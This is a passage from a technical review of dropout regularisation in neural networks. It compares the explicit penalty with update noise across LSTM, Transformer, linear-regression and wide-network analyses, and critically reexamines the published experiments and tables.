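Wei and colleagues had formulas for both the penalty and the noise, so they could train the LSTM without dropout masks. The table shows the best validation perplexities.

| Training method | Penn Treebank | WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 122.16 | 144.12 |
| Weight decay, tuned | 112.04 | 137.50 |
| Dropout, 32 masks per step | 89.12 | 98.10 |
| Dropout, 8 masks per step | 83.82 | 95.91 |
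| Dropout, 8 masks, plus noise from the formula | 74.49 | 90.87 |
| Ordinary dropout | 73.76 | 90.97 |
| Penalty from the formula, no masks | 84.52 | 92.26 |
| Penalty and noise from the formulas, no masks | 72.99 | 84.57 |

Together, the two formulas did slightly better than dropout on Penn Treebank and clearly better on WikiText-2. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the loss is the better scale for measuring how much the penalty and the noise each contribute. Ordinary dropout lowers the loss on Penn Treebank by 0.50, and dropout with 32 masks lowers it by 0.32. Removing the noise therefore removed about 37 per cent of dropout's benefit there and about 16 per cent on WikiText-2, so the penalty was responsible for most of the improvement on both.

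The penalty alone did better than 32 masks, and Wei and colleagues took this as confirmation that their formula captures the explicit effect of dropout. I read this more cautiously, as evidence that the formula is a good regulariser.

The runs differ from the dropout objective in that the coefficient is apparently twice what the expansion gives, the formula omits the remainder, and the penalty is itself a noisy estimate.

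That estimate is noisy because the large vocabulary makes the full Hessian impractical to compute. The Hessian equals the average of the squared loss gradient over labels drawn from the model's own predictions, the same link between curvature and squared gradients that relates dropout to AdaGrad. So at each step the procedure draws one word from the model's prediction, treats it as the correct answer, and sums the squares of hⱼgⱼ. It ignores how the weights affect which word it draws, which biases the gradient of the penalty. The random draw also means that even the run with the penalty alone contains some randomness. Using eight samples instead of one barely changed the perplexity on Penn Treebank (84.27) and made it worse on WikiText-2 (94.73).

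Computing the penalty also makes each step take about three times as long as with dropout, and the penalty and noise together add seven to eight times the runtime per step. However, training needed fewer steps.

### Why the loss Hessian matters

To test which part of the formula matters, Wei and colleagues replaced the Hessian with the identity matrix, so that the penalty weighted changes in every word's score equally, however improbable the word. After thorough tuning, the best perplexity on Penn Treebank was 108.76, close to the 112.04 for weight decay and much worse than the 84.52 with the Hessian. Most of the thousands of words in the vocabulary have almost no chance of coming next, so the identity version mostly penalises changes in scores that hardly affect the prediction.

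A second replacement used the squared loss gradient for the true next word instead of a word drawn from the model. When tuned and used without the noise, it reached 84.06, as good as the Hessian version. With the noise added, it reached only 79.54, against 72.99 for the Hessian version. The data clearly rule out equal weighting, but the choice between the other two weightings mattered only with the noise added.

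Wei and colleagues support the loss weighting with a generalisation bound for linear classifiers under cross-entropy. Its leading terms shrink when the gradient and curvature of the loss are small on the training data, even if the weights are fairly large. The bound does not cover deep networks, and it still assumes a limit on the weights. It also contains the cube of ln(nc), where n is the number of examples and c the number of classes. This factor is about 12,000 for a million examples and 10,000 classes, so the bound explains the form of the penalty but is too loose to be numerically useful.

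### The noise on larger datasets

The same experiment gave a different result on WikiText-103, which has about 103 million words and symbols. Wei and colleagues trained Transformer-XL, a Transformer that keeps a memory of earlier text, with a dropout rate of 0.1. They also trained a quasi-recurrent network (QRNN), a faster relative of the LSTM.

| Model and data | 1 mask | 2 masks | 4 masks | 8 masks |
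|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer-XL, all of WikiText-103 | 23.39 | 23.13 | 23.14 | – |
| Transformer-XL, one fifth of WikiText-103 | 46.05 | 46.07 | 47.40 | – |
| QRNN, all of WikiText-103 | 34.24 | 33.35 | 32.74 | 32.78 |

On the full dataset, reducing the noise did not harm Transformer-XL and improved the QRNN. Without regularisation, Transformer-XL had a perplexity of 29.45, so dropout still helped a great deal. The penalty alone, with no masks, lowered this to 24.12 and achieved about 87 per cent of dropout's reduction in loss.

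Wei and colleagues inferred in 2020 that the noise matters on small datasets but not on large ones, and that this depends on dataset size rather than architecture. The best evidence is the run on one fifth of the data, which kept the same model and changed only the amount of text. The effect in that run was modest, at 1.35 points of perplexity with four masks and nothing with two. The larger experiment differs from the LSTM experiments in dropout rate as well as dataset size. Its rate was 0.1 rather than 0.4, which lowers λ from 0.67 to 0.11, so each mask caused about a sixth of the variance. The tables give one perplexity per setting, with no spread across runs.

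The update noise can matter little even when the dataset is small. Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Implicit regularization of dropout*, trained a network with 1,000 hidden units on 1,000 handwritten digits. Dropout on the hidden layer raised test accuracy from 79 per cent to above 88 per cent. Training without masks on the ordinary loss plus the exact penalty also gave more than 88 per cent, and this network had nearly the same training loss and penalty as the dropout network at every dropout rate. Adding a further term, which is proportional to the learning rate and contains the effect of the noise, improved accuracy only slightly. Zhang and Xu used full-batch gradient descent with learning rates of 0.05 or less, so the noise had much less scope to affect training than it did in the language models.

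Random updates can still be useful when the dataset is large. In *On Surprising Effectiveness of Masking Updates in Adaptive Optimizers*, Joo, Xia and colleagues (2026) randomly mask the parameter updates but not the activations, so there is no dropout penalty. They report consistent gains in pre-training language models. In a model with a billion parameters, a refined version that also checks whether each gradient agrees with the recent direction of training lowered perplexity by more than 19 per cent compared with Adam, the standard optimiser. This does not contradict the table, because masking updates is a different source of randomness from dropout's masks and the refined version does more than add noise. But it does mean that the 2020 conclusion applies to the noise that dropout produced in those models, not to random updates in general. Width also matters. In *Dropout and Random Gradient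 Masking Are Asymptotically Equivalent in Large ResNets*, Maass and Chizat (2026) prove that the penalty vanishes in sufficiently large residual networks at a fixed dropout rate.

### A deterministic penalty for Transformers

The best dropout penalty for a Transformer is harder to work out because attention multiplies masked quantities together. The layer multiplies each token's input (a token is a word, or a patch of an image) by three weight matrices to get three vectors, called a query, a key and a value. The score between two tokens is the product of one token's query and the other's key. A softmax turns the scores into weights, and the layer outputs the weighted average of the values.

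The penalty of Arora and colleagues had worked badly when applied directly to these layers. *Explicit Dropout* derives its own penalties for the query, key, value and feed-forward layers, starting from each layer's output rather than the network's loss. Let each row of X be one token's input, and let X̃ be the part of X that a mask removes. If the layer multiplies its inputs by a weight matrix W, removing X̃ changes the output by X̃Wᵀ. The penalty is half the squared size of this change, averaged over masks. For queries and keys, the penalty instead uses the change in the attention scores before the softmax.

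The calculation needs the average of X̃ᵀX̃. Two different features both disappear with probability p², so the entry for that pair is p² times the corresponding entry of XᵀX. A single feature disappears with probability p, so the diagonal entries should have the factor p. The derivation uses p² for these as well. The penalty for the value and feed-forward layers then simplifies to

(p²/2) · ‖XWᵀ‖²,

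where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. This is a plain L2 penalty on the layer's own outputs.

The derivation omits the variance caused by the masks, which is p(1−p) times the diagonal of XᵀX. The term it keeps exists only because the surviving inputs are left unscaled, which makes a masked input smaller on average than a clean one. With the usual factor 1/(1−p), that term would be zero and the whole penalty would come from the variance. For example, if an output receives contributions of 2 and 3 at p = 0.2, half the average squared change is 1.54, but the published formula gives 0.5. If the contributions are 5 and −5, the correct value is 4 and the formula gives 0. A dropout penalty is normally largest when contributions offset one another, but this formula does not penalise them.

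For queries and keys, the formula reduces to p²/2 times the sum of the squared attention scores, apart from a constant. The query and key penalties are therefore the same quantity, although *Explicit Dropout* presents them separately. This would explain why they gave almost the same results on most tasks.

The experiments use the same image classifier as the test of Arora and colleagues' penalty on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and add three smaller tasks with two-layer Transformers. Two detect actions in THUMOS14 videos, using features from networks pre-trained on the Kinetics and ActivityNet video collections respectively, and the third classifies music by genre on the GTZAN dataset. The dropout rate is always 0.2, and each result is an average over five runs. The table gives accuracy in per cent, or mean average precision for the videos. All the penalty columns include the feed-forward penalty.

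| Task | Best result with masks | Feed-forward penalty only | With value penalty | With query penalty | With key penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.45 | 86.14 | 86.38 | 83.92 | 84.06 |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.11 | 56.81 | 55.15 | 53.79 | 51.53 |
| THUMOS14, Kinetics features | 64.58 | 63.96 | 64.68 | 63.70 | 63.78 |
| THUMOS14, ActivityNet features | 55.87 | 54.92 | 56.51 | 54.98 | 54.92 |
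| GTZAN | 85.00 | 85.16 | 85.00 | 85.68 | 85.78 |

The best penalty beat the best masks on four of the five rows, by 0.1 to 0.9 points. The standard deviations across runs were mostly between 0.3 and 0.9, so the lead on CIFAR-10 is probably real and the one on the Kinetics features is not. On CIFAR-100, every penalty scored at least 2.3 points below the masks. The conclusion of *Explicit Dropout* nevertheless describes the value penalty as especially beneficial on CIFAR-100, where it scored 55.15 against 59.11 for the masks.

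The comparison also favours the penalties, because their strength was tuned on validation data while the masks kept a single dropout rate. On CIFAR-10 the strength hardly mattered. At the best learning rate, accuracy stayed between 85.92 and 86.38 as the strength of the value penalty varied 50-fold. There is no run without any dropout or penalty, so it is unclear whether the penalty had any effect on that task.

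The formula leaves out the mask variance and gives every output the same weight, as the identity version did on Penn Treebank, so these results provide little evidence about the true dropout penalty in a Transformer. Training the same classifier with several masks averaged at each step would keep dropout's real penalty and remove most of the noise, which would show whether the deficit on CIFAR-100 comes from the formula or from the missing noise.

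## When the penalty disappears: learning rate, width and training dynamics

A penalty can replace dropout only if training with random masks ends near the minimum of the dropout objective D. Linear regression is the simplest case to check because D then has a single minimiser with a known formula.

### Linear regression: the right average with extra scatter

Clara, Langer and Schmidt-Hieber (2024), in *Dropout Regularization Versus ℓ2-Penalization in the Linear Model*, follow gradient descent on the whole training set, with a fixed learning rate η and one fresh mask per step that removes the same features from every example. They prove that the weights, averaged over the random masks, converge exponentially fast to the ridge-type solution (XᵀX + λ·diag(XᵀX))⁻¹Xᵀy. (They leave the kept features unscaled, so their version of the solution is larger by a factor of 1/(1−p).)

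A single run does not settle there. Suppose there are two features, XᵀX has 1 on its diagonal and ½ off it, and both entries of Xᵀy are 1.5. Least squares gives both weights the value 1, and the ridge-type solution at p = 0.5 gives both the value 0.6. At that solution, the gradients under the four masks are:

| Features kept | Probability | Gradient for the first weight | Gradient for the second weight |
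|---|---|---|---|
| both | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| first only | 0.25 | −0.6 | 0 |
| second only | 0.25 | 0 | −0.6 |
| neither | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

When the weights are 0.6, the gradients average to zero over the four masks, but most masks still push the weights away, and no other setting of the weights makes all four gradients zero. The weights therefore keep fluctuating around 0.6. In this example their standard deviation is about 0.07 at a learning rate of 0.1 and about 0.02 at 0.01.

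The fluctuation comes from correlation between features. If the off-diagonal entries of XᵀX were zero, the gradient at the ridge-type solution would be zero under every mask. Clara and colleagues prove that when XᵀX is invertible and every feature correlates with at least one other, the extra variance is at least a positive amount proportional to the learning rate. They also prove that no linear estimator with the same average has a smaller variance than the ridge-type solution. So in linear regression the update noise only makes the weights less accurate, whereas in Wei and colleagues' language models it lowered the loss on new text.

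Lowering the learning rate removes the scatter, and so does averaging the weights over all the steps so far. The averaged weights converge to the ridge-type solution, with a squared error that falls like one over the number of steps.

Li, Schmidt-Hieber and Wu (2024), in *Asymptotics of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Dropout Regularization in Linear Models*, describe the scatter more fully. If η is below 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of XᵀX, the weights converge to the same limiting distribution whatever their starting values. This holds even when there are more features than examples, where the result of plain gradient descent depends partly on the starting values. The typical distance from the ridge-type solution is of order √η, and for small η the distribution is close to Gaussian. The paper also analyses steps that each use a single new example. The weights then scatter even if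 the features are uncorrelated, because the examples are random.

Clara and colleagues also study a variant that computes the gradient on the full model and only then masks it. This variant has no penalty. At the least-squares solution the full gradient is zero, and a masked zero is still zero, so training converges to ordinary least squares without any scatter. **The penalty exists only because the same mask acts on both the prediction and the gradient.**

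This result needs XᵀX to be invertible. If the only training example has features (1, 1) and target 1, any two weights that sum to 1 fit it, and the masks determine which of these solutions a run reaches. Wide networks can usually fit their training data in many ways, so masking the gradient could affect them even though it doesn't change the least-squares solution when XᵀX is invertible.

### Five regimes for wide networks

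In linear regression, the penalty describes dropout accurately if the learning rate is small enough. *Phase Diagram of Dropout for Two-Layer Neural Networks in the Mean-Field Regime* determines how small the learning rate has to be in a wide network. The network has r hidden units, and its output is the average of their contributions, f(x) = (1/r) Σⱼ aⱼ(x). Training multiplies the gradient by r so that the speed at which a unit moves does not depend on the width. The loss is half the squared error.

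In this network the dropout penalty is λ/(2r) times the average squared contribution of a unit. At p = 0.5 with 1,000 units, the multiplier is 0.0005. As in matrix factorisation, the penalty vanishes as the width r grows unless λ grows in proportion to r, which requires the keep probability 1−p to shrink like 1/r.

Such a small keep probability has a side effect on the steps. A surviving unit has its activation multiplied by 1/(1−p), so it moves as if the learning rate were η/(1−p). With 4,000 units, one expected survivor per step and η = 0.25, this effective learning rate is 1,000. Keeping it bounded forces η to shrink like 1/r as well. The two quantities that decide what happens are therefore

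α = η/(1−p), the effective learning rate of a surviving unit, and
β = 1/(r(1−p)), one over the expected number of survivors.

As the width grows, training falls into one of five regimes. Gradient flow here means gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

| Keep probability 1−p | Learning rate η | Behaviour of a very wide network |
|---|---|---|
| fixed | fixed | At each step a random fraction 1−p of the units moves, each with step size α |
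| shrinks more slowly than 1/r | shrinks in proportion to 1−p | Each unit jumps at its own random times, with step size α |
| fixed, or shrinks more slowly than 1/r | shrinks faster than 1−p | Gradient flow on the ordinary loss, with no effect of dropout |
| proportional to 1/r | shrinks faster than 1/r | Gradient flow on the loss plus the penalty |
| proportional to 1/r | proportional to 1/r | Penalty and random effects together |

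The paper proves the first four limits and argues informally for the last. Only the last two contain the penalty, and both need a learning rate of order 1/r or smaller. Covering a given stretch of gradient-flow time takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η, so training takes about r times as many steps as with a fixed learning rate. Adding the penalty to the loss and leaving out the masks gives the same limit and also works at ordinary learning rates.

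Practitioners work in the first regime, where neither p nor η depends on the width. The paper proves that in this regime, as the width goes to infinity, dropout and gradient-only masking move each unit along the same path over a fixed number of steps. Gradient-only masking has no penalty in linear regression.

### Three effects in one update

The reason becomes visible when we write out the update of one unit. Take a single training example and let bⱼ be the scaled mask of unit j, which averages 1. Let e = f − y be the error of the full network, and let gᵢ be the gradient of unit i's contribution aᵢ with respect to its own weights. Dropout changes those weights by

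−η·bᵢ·gᵢ·(e + (1/r) Σⱼ (bⱼ − 1)aⱼ).

This splits into four parts if we write the bᵢ in front of e as 1 + (bᵢ − 1) and separate unit i from the other units in the sum.

1. **Ordinary update:** −η·gᵢ·e.
2. **Random thinning:** −η·(bᵢ − 1)·gᵢ·e. The unit skips some updates and takes larger steps in the others, and the average effect is zero.
3. **Propagation noise:** −η·bᵢ·gᵢ·(1/r) Σ (bⱼ − 1)aⱼ, summed over the other units. Their masks disturb the prediction, but they are independent of bᵢ, so this also averages to zero.
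4. **Penalty:** −(η/r)·bᵢ(bᵢ − 1)·gᵢ·aᵢ. The average of bᵢ² − bᵢ is the variance of the mask, λ, so the average of this part is −(ηλ/r)·gᵢ·aᵢ, which is a gradient step on (λ/2r)·aᵢ².

(The paper reaches the same three effects with a second, independent mask, but its printed penalty term omits a piece that averages to zero.)

Random thinning and propagation noise partly cancel from step to step, while the penalty adds up. Over 1/η steps, thinning accumulates to about √(ηλ), propagation noise to about √(αλ/r), and the penalty to λ/r. With 4,000 units, η = 0.25 and p = 0.4, these multipliers are 0.41, 0.008 and 0.0002. Thinning has the largest effect as long as the network makes errors of ordinary size. But thinning is proportional to the error e, so it vanishes once the network fits its training data exactly, while the penalty and propagation noise remain.

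### What the digit experiment supports

The paper's experiments test the effects separately on a two-layer ReLU network of width 4,000, trained to tell the handwritten digits 4 and 7 apart. Training uses logistic loss, batches of 64 images, 40,000 steps and dropout rates from 0.1 to 0.4, with ten repetitions. One version has no dropout, and the others apply masks to the forward pass only, to the backward pass only, to both passes with independent masks, or to both with the same mask, which is ordinary dropout.

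Masking only the backward pass nearly matched the test loss of ordinary dropout. Adding independent masks in the forward pass did not help and sometimes hurt. Early in training, both of these variants had the same loss curves as ordinary dropout, so thinning the backward pass explains all of dropout's early speed-up.

The paper suggests why thinning may speed up training. Whether a step lowers the loss depends mostly on the average step across all units and only weakly on how much the steps differ between units. Suppose the curvature that responds to the average step is ten times the curvature that responds to the average *squared* step. Then at p = 0.5 the largest safe learning rate falls by only about 8 per cent, while each surviving unit moves twice as far at the same learning rate.

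This explains faster training better than it explains regularisation. In the paper's other experiment, with p = 0.3, a network learned from 500 examples labelled by a smaller network. Backward-only masking did about as well as plain gradient descent, and both did better than dropout because the forward-pass noise was harmful.

The digit experiment is also unlikely to reveal an effect of the penalty, because it reports each run's lowest test loss. This amounts to stopping each run at the ideal moment, before most overfitting happens.

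The theorem also allows a slow effect, because it fixes the training time as the width grows. At finite width the penalty keeps accumulating, and with squared loss and the settings above, its multiplier reaches 1 after r/(ηλ) = 24,000 steps. The logistic loss has a curvature of at most ¼, which weakens the penalty at least fourfold, but the penalty could still have a modest influence over 40,000 steps.

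The theorem also assumes a two-layer network trained with squared loss, and it requires each unit's contribution and its derivatives to stay bounded, which excludes standard ReLU networks. It applies one mask to all training examples at each step, whereas most software draws a separate mask for each example. Separate masks partly average out the random effects within a batch, but not the penalty. In a batch of 64, this could reduce thinning by a factor of up to 8, to a multiplier of about 0.05, still far above the penalty's 0.0002.

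### A case where the penalty does the work

In Zhang and Xu's experiment on 1,000 digits, by contrast, the penalty alone nearly matched dropout in a network of width 1,000. This may be partly because of how the units share the output. If 1,000 units each contribute 0.001, the output is 1 and the sum of squared contributions is 0.001. If they contribute about ±0.032 with random signs, the output is also of order 1, but the sum of squares is 1 and the penalty is a thousand times as large. Mean-field networks like those in the phase diagram share the output in the first way. Zhang and Xu start several experiments from large random weights, in a regime where a wide network without dropout fits the data while its weights hardly move. In that regime the contributions largely cancel, and the penalty is large.

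Their account of the dynamics keeps the penalty and the learning rate separate. When dropout acts on the last hidden layer and the loss is squared error, the average path of training stays close to gradient flow on

L + R + (η/4)·(average squared length of the masked gradient).

The penalty R does not depend on the learning rate. The last term contains the variance of the masked gradient, so it pushes training towards parameters where the update noise is small. To test the formula, Zhang and Xu trained a convolutional network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with dropout at various learning rates, and also at a very small learning rate with the last term added by hand. The term's best coefficient was close to the best learning rate, as predicted.

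**Condensed weights.** With dropout, the incoming weights of many hidden units line up in a few directions, so the network behaves like a much narrower one. Zhang and Xu call this condensation. Suppose two ReLU units must together output 2 on one example and 4 on another. If one unit outputs (2, 1) on the two examples and the other outputs (0, 3), the sum of squares is 14. If both output (1, 2), it is 10, the minimum. The penalty therefore favours two units that respond in the same way. For the same reason, splitting a unit into copies lowers the penalty.

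Zhang and Xu prove a more general version for networks with one-dimensional inputs and an added linear term. If a network fits every training point but its curve bends back and forth more often than the data require, a tiny change to the network lowers the penalty and keeps the fit. The same is true if the network fits every training point and two units facing the same way have their kinks at different places between the same two neighbouring interior points. The theorem restricts the shape of the fitted curve, but it does not bound the error between the points.

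The experiments agree with the theorem. A tanh network with 1,000 hidden units was trained on data from a network with two hidden units and six free parameters. It generalised well from more than six examples with dropout, but badly without it. Gradient descent on batches of two examples did not produce condensation, so gradient noise alone is not enough.

**Flat minima.** Zhang and Xu also prove that, at an exact fit of a two-layer ReLU network, gradient flow on L + R lowers the sum of the curvatures of the training loss wherever the penalty's gradient is not zero. Many researchers associate flat minima with better generalisation, but this measure of flatness can differ between networks that compute the same function. For a single active unit with input 1 and both weights equal to 1, the sum is 2. Multiplying the incoming weight by 10 and dividing the outgoing one by 10 raises the sum to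 about 100 but leaves the function and the dropout penalty unchanged.

In all four comparisons, the dropout network reached a flatter solution and was more accurate on test data. Accuracy rose from 98.1 to 98.7 per cent on MNIST and from 59.2 to 60.6 per cent for a network trained on 2,048 CIFAR-10 images. The gains were much larger for a residual network on CIFAR-100 (34.1 to 54.7 per cent) and for a Transformer trained on 2,048 examples from the translation dataset Multi30k (34.7 to 49.3 per cent). These results do not establish whether flatness caused the gains. The formula's penalty term R produced flatter solutions than its learning-rate term.

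### Noise that hidden units share

Mori and Mignacco find that dropout can help even without a fixed training set. They train a "student" network with K hidden units on a new example at every step. The labels come from a fixed "teacher" network with M hidden units, plus noise of variance σ². The inputs are Gaussian, and a small set of differential equations describes how well the student's units align with the teacher and with one another.

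When a two-unit student learns from a one-unit teacher, each student unit picks up the teacher's direction plus a random component from noisy individual examples. Without dropout, both units learn from the same examples, so their random components are similar and add up in the output. Dropout makes each unit miss a random subset of the examples, so the components partly cancel. The early-training formulas give a correlation of 1−p between the two components. Dropout also leaves each unit less well aligned with the teacher, because the unit gets fewer updates. In the paper's example, with σ = 0.3, a learning rate of 1 and p = 0.32, the partial cancellation outweighed the poorer alignment.

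For a student that starts from zero, the early change in generalisation error is proportional to

η(M/3 + σ²)·[(1−p)³ + (K−1)(1−p)⁴] − M(1−p)².

The last term is the benefit of learning the teacher. In the bracket, the first term is the noise in individual units, and the second is the noise that pairs of units share, which grows with K. (The paper prints the two exponents in the bracket the wrong way round, but its formula for the best rate is correct.) Minimising the expression gives the best dropout rate, here for M = 1 and η = 1:

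| Student units K | σ² = 0 | σ² = 0.25 | σ² = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.82 |

At a learning rate of 1, the best dropout rate rises with both the label noise and the number of hidden units. If we also choose the learning rate to minimise the error, the best dropout rate is zero in every case. For K = 2 and σ² = 1, the best learning rate is about 0.19. Early in training, dropout therefore compensates for steps that are too large.

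Later, the error reaches a plateau on which every student unit resembles all the teacher units equally. For very small learning rates and many student units, the best dropout rate on the plateau is 1/12, whatever the label noise. At larger learning rates, label noise raises the best rate in nearly all the cases that Mori and Mignacco compute. To leave the plateau, student units must specialise in particular teacher units. When the student and teacher have the same number of units and the learning rate is small, dropout above a critical rate prevents this specialisation, so training stays on the plateau. In simulations with little label noise, a dropout rate near zero was best, while with strong noise an unspecialised student with heavy dropout had the lower error. At intermediate noise levels, the best rate fell as training got longer.

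Because no example repeats, the average generalisation gap is zero with or without dropout. Dropout improves predictions here by reducing the damage from noisy steps.

### When no path survives

In a deep network, the very high dropout rates that preserve the penalty at large width cause another problem. If a mask removes every unit in a layer, no signal passes from input to output. Devlin and Sanders (2025), in *Dropout Neural Network Training Viewed from a Percolation Perspective*, compare this with percolation, the question in physics of whether a fluid finds a way through a porous material. With k hidden layers of r units, the probability that at least one path survives is

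(1 − pʳ)ᵏ.

Dropout often cuts every path through a network when the layers are narrower than about ln k/ln(1/p) units, where k is the number of hidden layers and p is the dropout rate. With p = 0.5 and 1,000 hidden layers, this threshold is about 10 units, and at that width a path survives in 38 per cent of steps. At a width of 100, dropout almost never cuts every path, so constant dropout rates are harmless in networks of ordinary width.

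Dropout rates that rise with width can break every path through the network. If each layer keeps one unit on average, a wide layer is empty with probability of about 0.37. In a network with ten hidden layers, some path then survives in only about 1 per cent of steps. If each layer keeps ten units on average, such breaks are rare again.

For networks without biases, Devlin and Sanders prove that a training step changes no weights if dropout leaves no path from input to output. The expected distance the weights move is at most a constant times the probability of a path times the sum of the learning rates. If depth grows too fast compared with width and training time, the weights stay near their starting values and the network learns nothing. With biases, a step without a path can still adjust the output, but the output does not depend on the input, and Devlin and Sanders argue informally that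 training breaks down in this case too. Their model has no skip connections, which would carry the signal past an empty layer, and they leave open whether practical networks ever reach the depths at which training fails.

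## Do the theories predict measured generalisation gaps?

The analyses of the dropout penalty make four predictions that experiments on real data can check:

1. Raising the dropout rate shrinks the generalisation gap.
2. A fixed rate loses strength as a layer gets wider, because the induced penalty is proportional to λ/r.
3. Dropout makes the hidden units contribute more equally to the output.
4. Networks with a smaller total flow α have a smaller gap.

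Arora and colleagues tested all four, on film ratings and on images, and averaged each result over 50 runs.

### Film ratings

Arora and colleagues trained the matrix-completion model, with r factors per user and film, on MovieLens for 100 passes over the data, using a learning rate of 1 and batches of 2,000 ratings. The table gives the root mean squared error on test ratings. For training without dropout, it shows both the final error and the lowest error at any point. Finding the lowest error requires checking the test ratings during training.

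| Factors r | No dropout, end of training | No dropout, best moment | p = 0.1 | p = 0.2 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.8041 | 0.7938 | 0.7805 | 0.7850 | 0.7991 | 0.8186 |
| 110 | 0.8431 | 0.7873 | 0.7988 | 0.7813 | 0.7742 | 0.7743 |
| 190 | 0.8473 | 0.7844 | 0.8069 | 0.7879 | 0.7772 | 0.7720 |

At every width, a higher dropout rate raised the training error and shrank the gap, as predicted. But with 30 factors, a rate of 0.4 gave a higher test error than no dropout (0.8186 against 0.8041), because the training error rose by more than the gap fell. With 190 factors, the same rate gave the lowest error in the row.

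The table also allows a sharper test than Arora and colleagues made of it. If the induced penalty does the work, then settings with the same λ/r should perform about equally well, whatever their rate and width. Four of the settings they ran have a λ/r of between 0.0035 and 0.0039:

| Factors r | Dropout rate | λ/r | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.1 | 0.0037 | 0.7805 |
| 70 | 0.2 | 0.0036 | 0.7771 |
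| 110 | 0.3 | 0.0039 | 0.7742 |
| 190 | 0.4 | 0.0035 | 0.7720 |

These errors differ by less than 0.01. As the width changes, the error ranges from 0.7805 to 0.8069 at a fixed rate of 0.1, and from 0.7720 to 0.8186 at a fixed rate of 0.4. The best rate at each width also gives a λ/r between 0.0035 and 0.0061. The error still falls slightly as r grows, as expected, since more factors allow a matrix of higher rank.

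This match is good evidence for the penalty account, and update noise explains it less well. In the analysis of wide two-layer networks, thinning was the largest random effect, and it depends on the dropout rate and the learning rate but not on the width. The smaller propagation noise does depend on λ/r, so the match doesn't rule out a contribution from noise.

Arora and colleagues stress that dropout beat training without it by more than 0.01 at every width, even when training without dropout was stopped at its best point on the test set. But choosing the best of four dropout rates for each width also uses the test set. With a single rate of 0.2 for all widths, dropout would have lost to ideal early stopping at 190 factors, 0.7879 to 0.7844. The range of rates is also narrow. The best rate was the lowest they tried at 30 factors and the highest at 190, so the true optimum could be lower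 at 30 factors and higher at 190.

### Two handwritten digits

To test their two-layer ReLU theory, Arora and colleagues trained networks to tell the digits 4 and 7 apart, at dropout rates of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 and a range of widths. They multiplied each image by a random sign, as their theorem for non-negative data requires. They trained for 30 passes with a learning rate of 0.001, and the networks classified every training image correctly.

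To measure co-adaptation they compared the flows cⱼ of the r hidden units:

φ = Σⱼcⱼ / √(r·Σⱼcⱼ²).

φ equals 1 when all units have the same flow, and 1/√r when one of the r units carries the whole output. With 100 units, φ is 0.1 if one unit carries all the flow and 0.71 if half of the units carry equal flow and the rest carry none. The numerator and denominator are the two sides of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality that links the penalty to α, so φ also measures how tight that step is.

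Higher dropout rates gave a higher φ, as predicted. Networks trained without dropout also tended to have fairly equal flows, and in the widest networks their φ approached that of the dropout networks. Equal contributions are therefore not specific to dropout. φ also does not capture what Hinton and colleagues meant by co-adaptation, because two units with equal flows and opposite signs that cancel each other's mistakes get the maximum φ of 1.

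At every width, the generalisation gap fell as the dropout rate rose, and the gap grew with width. This growth fits the idea that a fixed dropout rate regularises wider layers less. It fits less well with the guarantee for exact minimisers of the dropout objective, in which the limit on α does not depend on width. A likely reason for the mismatch is that 30 passes at a small learning rate don't bring the network to the minimum, so α can still grow with width.

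Arora and colleagues then plotted α/√n, the quantity in their complexity bound, against width. The curves for the four dropout rates were in the same order as the curves for the gap. They found the same agreement on Fashion-MNIST and on digits without the random signs, and concluded that the bound is "predictive of the generalization gap".

The bound predicts only the order of the four curves, since its value is far too large to be informative at this sample size. Predicting the order is also a weak test, because the dropout rate alone would have ranked the curves correctly. Every network was trained on the same number of examples, so dividing α by √n does not affect the comparison, and the experiment does not test how the gap shrinks with more data. A harder test would compare networks that have the same dropout rate but differ in α for some other reason, such as their starting weights or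 learning rate.

Arora and colleagues also tested convolutional networks with dropout on the last hidden layer only. No theorem covers this case, because a small flow through the last layer does not stop the layers below from memorising. They trained the networks on all ten classes of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with last hidden layers of 32 to 4,096 units, and found that the gap correlated well with √(r·R/n), where R is the dropout penalty. (Their formula for R includes λ, which would make the measure zero for every network without dropout, so the plots presumably leave λ out.) If the correlation is real, the lower layers did not memorise in this way when trained on real labels, but they may do so with random labels, which can be fitted only by memorising.

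### Random labels

In 2014, Srivastava and colleagues reported that dropout lowered test errors on image, speech, text and genetics tasks. Arora and colleagues note that many regard it as an essential part of AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet challenge by a wide margin. But lower test errors don't establish that dropout works by limiting what a network can fit.

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* bears on that question, and readers often cite it as evidence that networks memorise random labels in spite of dropout. Almost none of its experiments used dropout. The networks trained on CIFAR-10 had none, and the only model with it was Inception V3, a large convolutional network trained on 1.28 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. These are all the Inception V3 runs, with accuracies in per cent:

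| Labels | Data augmentation | Dropout | Weight decay | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | yes | yes | yes | 92.18 | 77.84 |
| True | yes | no | no | 92.33 | 72.95 |
| True | no | no | yes | 90.60 | 67.18 |
| True | no | no | no | 99.53 | 59.80 |
| Random | no | yes | yes | 91.18 | 0.09 |
| Random | no | no | yes | 87.81 | 0.12 |
| Random | no | no | no | 95.20 | 0.11 |

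Data augmentation means training on altered copies of the images, such as cropped or recoloured ones. Only two rows, the runs with random labels and weight decay, differ in dropout alone. In those runs, adding dropout raised training accuracy from 87.81 to 91.18 per cent. Nobody retuned the settings for random labels, so the difference may mean little, but it gives no sign that dropout limits memorisation.

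No two rows with true labels differ only in dropout, so the table cannot show how much dropout alone reduces the gap. The first two rows come closest. Their training accuracies are almost identical, and dropout and weight decay together cut the gap from 19.4 to 14.3 points. *Do deep nets really need weight decay and dropout?* (2018) later argued that data augmentation alone can supply the gains of both. On ImageNet it supplied most of them, adding 13.2 points of test accuracy to the unregularised network, and dropout and weight decay added another 4.9.

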